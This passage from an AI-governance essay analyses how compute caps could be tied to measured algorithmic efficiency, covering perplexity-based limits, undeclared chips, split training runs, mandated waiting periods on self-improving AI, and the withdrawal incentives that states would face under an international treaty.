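In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its loss after pretraining. At constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this type improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of their progress would have continued (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). By this estimate, a limit on loss would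 at most halve the pace of progress.

Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' models. The result also comes from a period without a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Both effects would raise the share of progress that continues under a limit.

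Developers could manipulate the loss as well. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on text containing that letter, because it assigns the text zero probability, but it can be as capable as any other model. Inspectors would notice a trick this crude, but subtler ones may exist.

Given these weaknesses, a sensible design would start with a scheduled cut and correct it each year for measured efficiency. Capability tests would only tighten the cap further. A developer that hid a dangerous ability would avoid an extra cut but could not stop the scheduled one.

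### Compute outside the register

All of these rules rely on the regulator knowing how much computing takes place. If some chips are undeclared, the regulator doesn't know, and the effect on the surplus count depends on how the owner uses those chips.

Suppose a developer with 50 permits has hidden chips that can do 20 units of work a year. If it moves 20 units of existing work onto them, it uses only 30 permits and appears to have a surplus of 20. An intake rule then reduces everybody's supply, although total computing has not changed. If it instead uses all 50 permits and the hidden chips as well, the surplus stays at zero and total computing rises by 20 units. A developer in a race would probably do this, so a zero surplus is weak evidence that nobody is cheating.

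Hidden chips also matter more as the legal cap falls. If the cap halves every year while efficiency doubles, declared chips keep providing 100 units of effective compute. The hidden chips provide 20 units at the start and 160 after three years, more than all the declared chips. An amount of cheating that inspectors could tolerate at the start might later be enough to make the cap fail.

A stockpile of chips that nobody has switched on uses no permits, so it doesn't affect the surplus count. The regulator would need a separate inventory of hardware to know about it.

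Developers can also move work to uses that the cap doesn't cover. Christoph, whose proposal covers only high-stakes training runs, acknowledges that developers might split a large run into pieces below the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that developers can also produce equally capable systems by training a model less and letting it compute longer on each answer. If they cut training from 100 units to 80 and make up for it with more computing per answer, 20 permits go unused. An intake rule would treat this as weak demand, although the models are as capable as before.

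Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* avoids part of this problem by counting a model's training and running together. It proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computing behind any AI output and a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A standards organisation would define what counts. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates every quarter, and later attach cryptographic proof of the computing behind each output.

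The essay also suggests chips that stop after a set amount of work unless a regulator renews their licence. That would make hiding such chips much less useful. It would not affect older chips that lack the feature, or chips made in a country that refuses to build it in.

### Rule or decision in current proposals

The leading American proposals to slow AI development rely mostly on decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models faster and faster. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. The government could also block risky training runs, which would take a decision in each case.

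The waiting period is itself a rule, but unlike a fixed compute cap, it becomes stricter as progress speeds up. Suppose each generation of models takes 180 days to develop and companies make no progress while they wait. A 60-day wait then slows progress by a quarter. If AI shortens development to 60 days, the same wait cuts the pace in half. The real effect would be smaller, because companies could keep working with their older models.

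Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which leaves Anthropic to judge which models qualify. Häggström (2026) quotes the pledge and attacks it as far too weak in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), but Anthropic would have to decide on each extension. Parekh reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Like backloading, that delay was a one-off decision.

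The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let officials decide whether to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If efficiency doubles every year, it will grow 2.8-fold in that time.

Existing law works in a similar way. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it requires the European Commission to adjust this threshold for better algorithms, but it contains no formula for doing so. The limits in *How to not build AGI* are likewise "adjustable as appropriate". None of these measures would automatically tighten a compute limit as measured efficiency rises.

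### What states would still have to negotiate

Such a rule would spare states from negotiating a new cap every year, but they would first have to agree on what it measures. A cap that followed OpenAI's pretraining loss would have tightened sharply in 2026, while one that followed the two capability indices would have continued on its earlier path. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration in three of four capability measures, beginning around when reasoning models appeared. The fourth showed none, possibly because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. A state that wanted a loose cap would have good technical arguments for choosing the fourth measure.

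States would also have to agree on who measures efficiency. The measuring body would need the best methods of rival companies, and each government would fear that the others could steal its companies' methods from that body. Inspectors could run the tests inside each company's own data centre and report only how much compute a standard task required. The states would still need a way to settle disputes over the result, and the United States and China have nothing comparable to the EU's majority voting and common court.

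The right to leave may be the hardest question. A surplus rule can work in the EU partly because a member gains little by quitting, but under a compute cap that keeps effective compute constant, the gain from quitting doubles every year.

Suppose two states each start with a quota of 50 units a year and enough chips to use it. If the quotas halve every year, after five years each state may use only about 1.6 units a year, and most of its chips stand idle. A state that left the treaty and switched them all on would have 32 times as much compute as its quota allowed, so in three months it could do eight years' worth of permitted computing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and a similar clause here would give the other state very little time to respond.

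The danger increases with the length of the agreement. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a deal between the two is probably necessary. If that is right, the agreement would have to last so long that the incentive to break it would become very large.

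States could reduce that incentive by destroying idle chips as the cap falls, or by storing them under joint guard. Chips that need regular licences from an international body to keep working would reduce it more, because a state that left the treaty would lose the use of them. But governments would have to accept, before the treaty began, that this body could switch off their most advanced computers.
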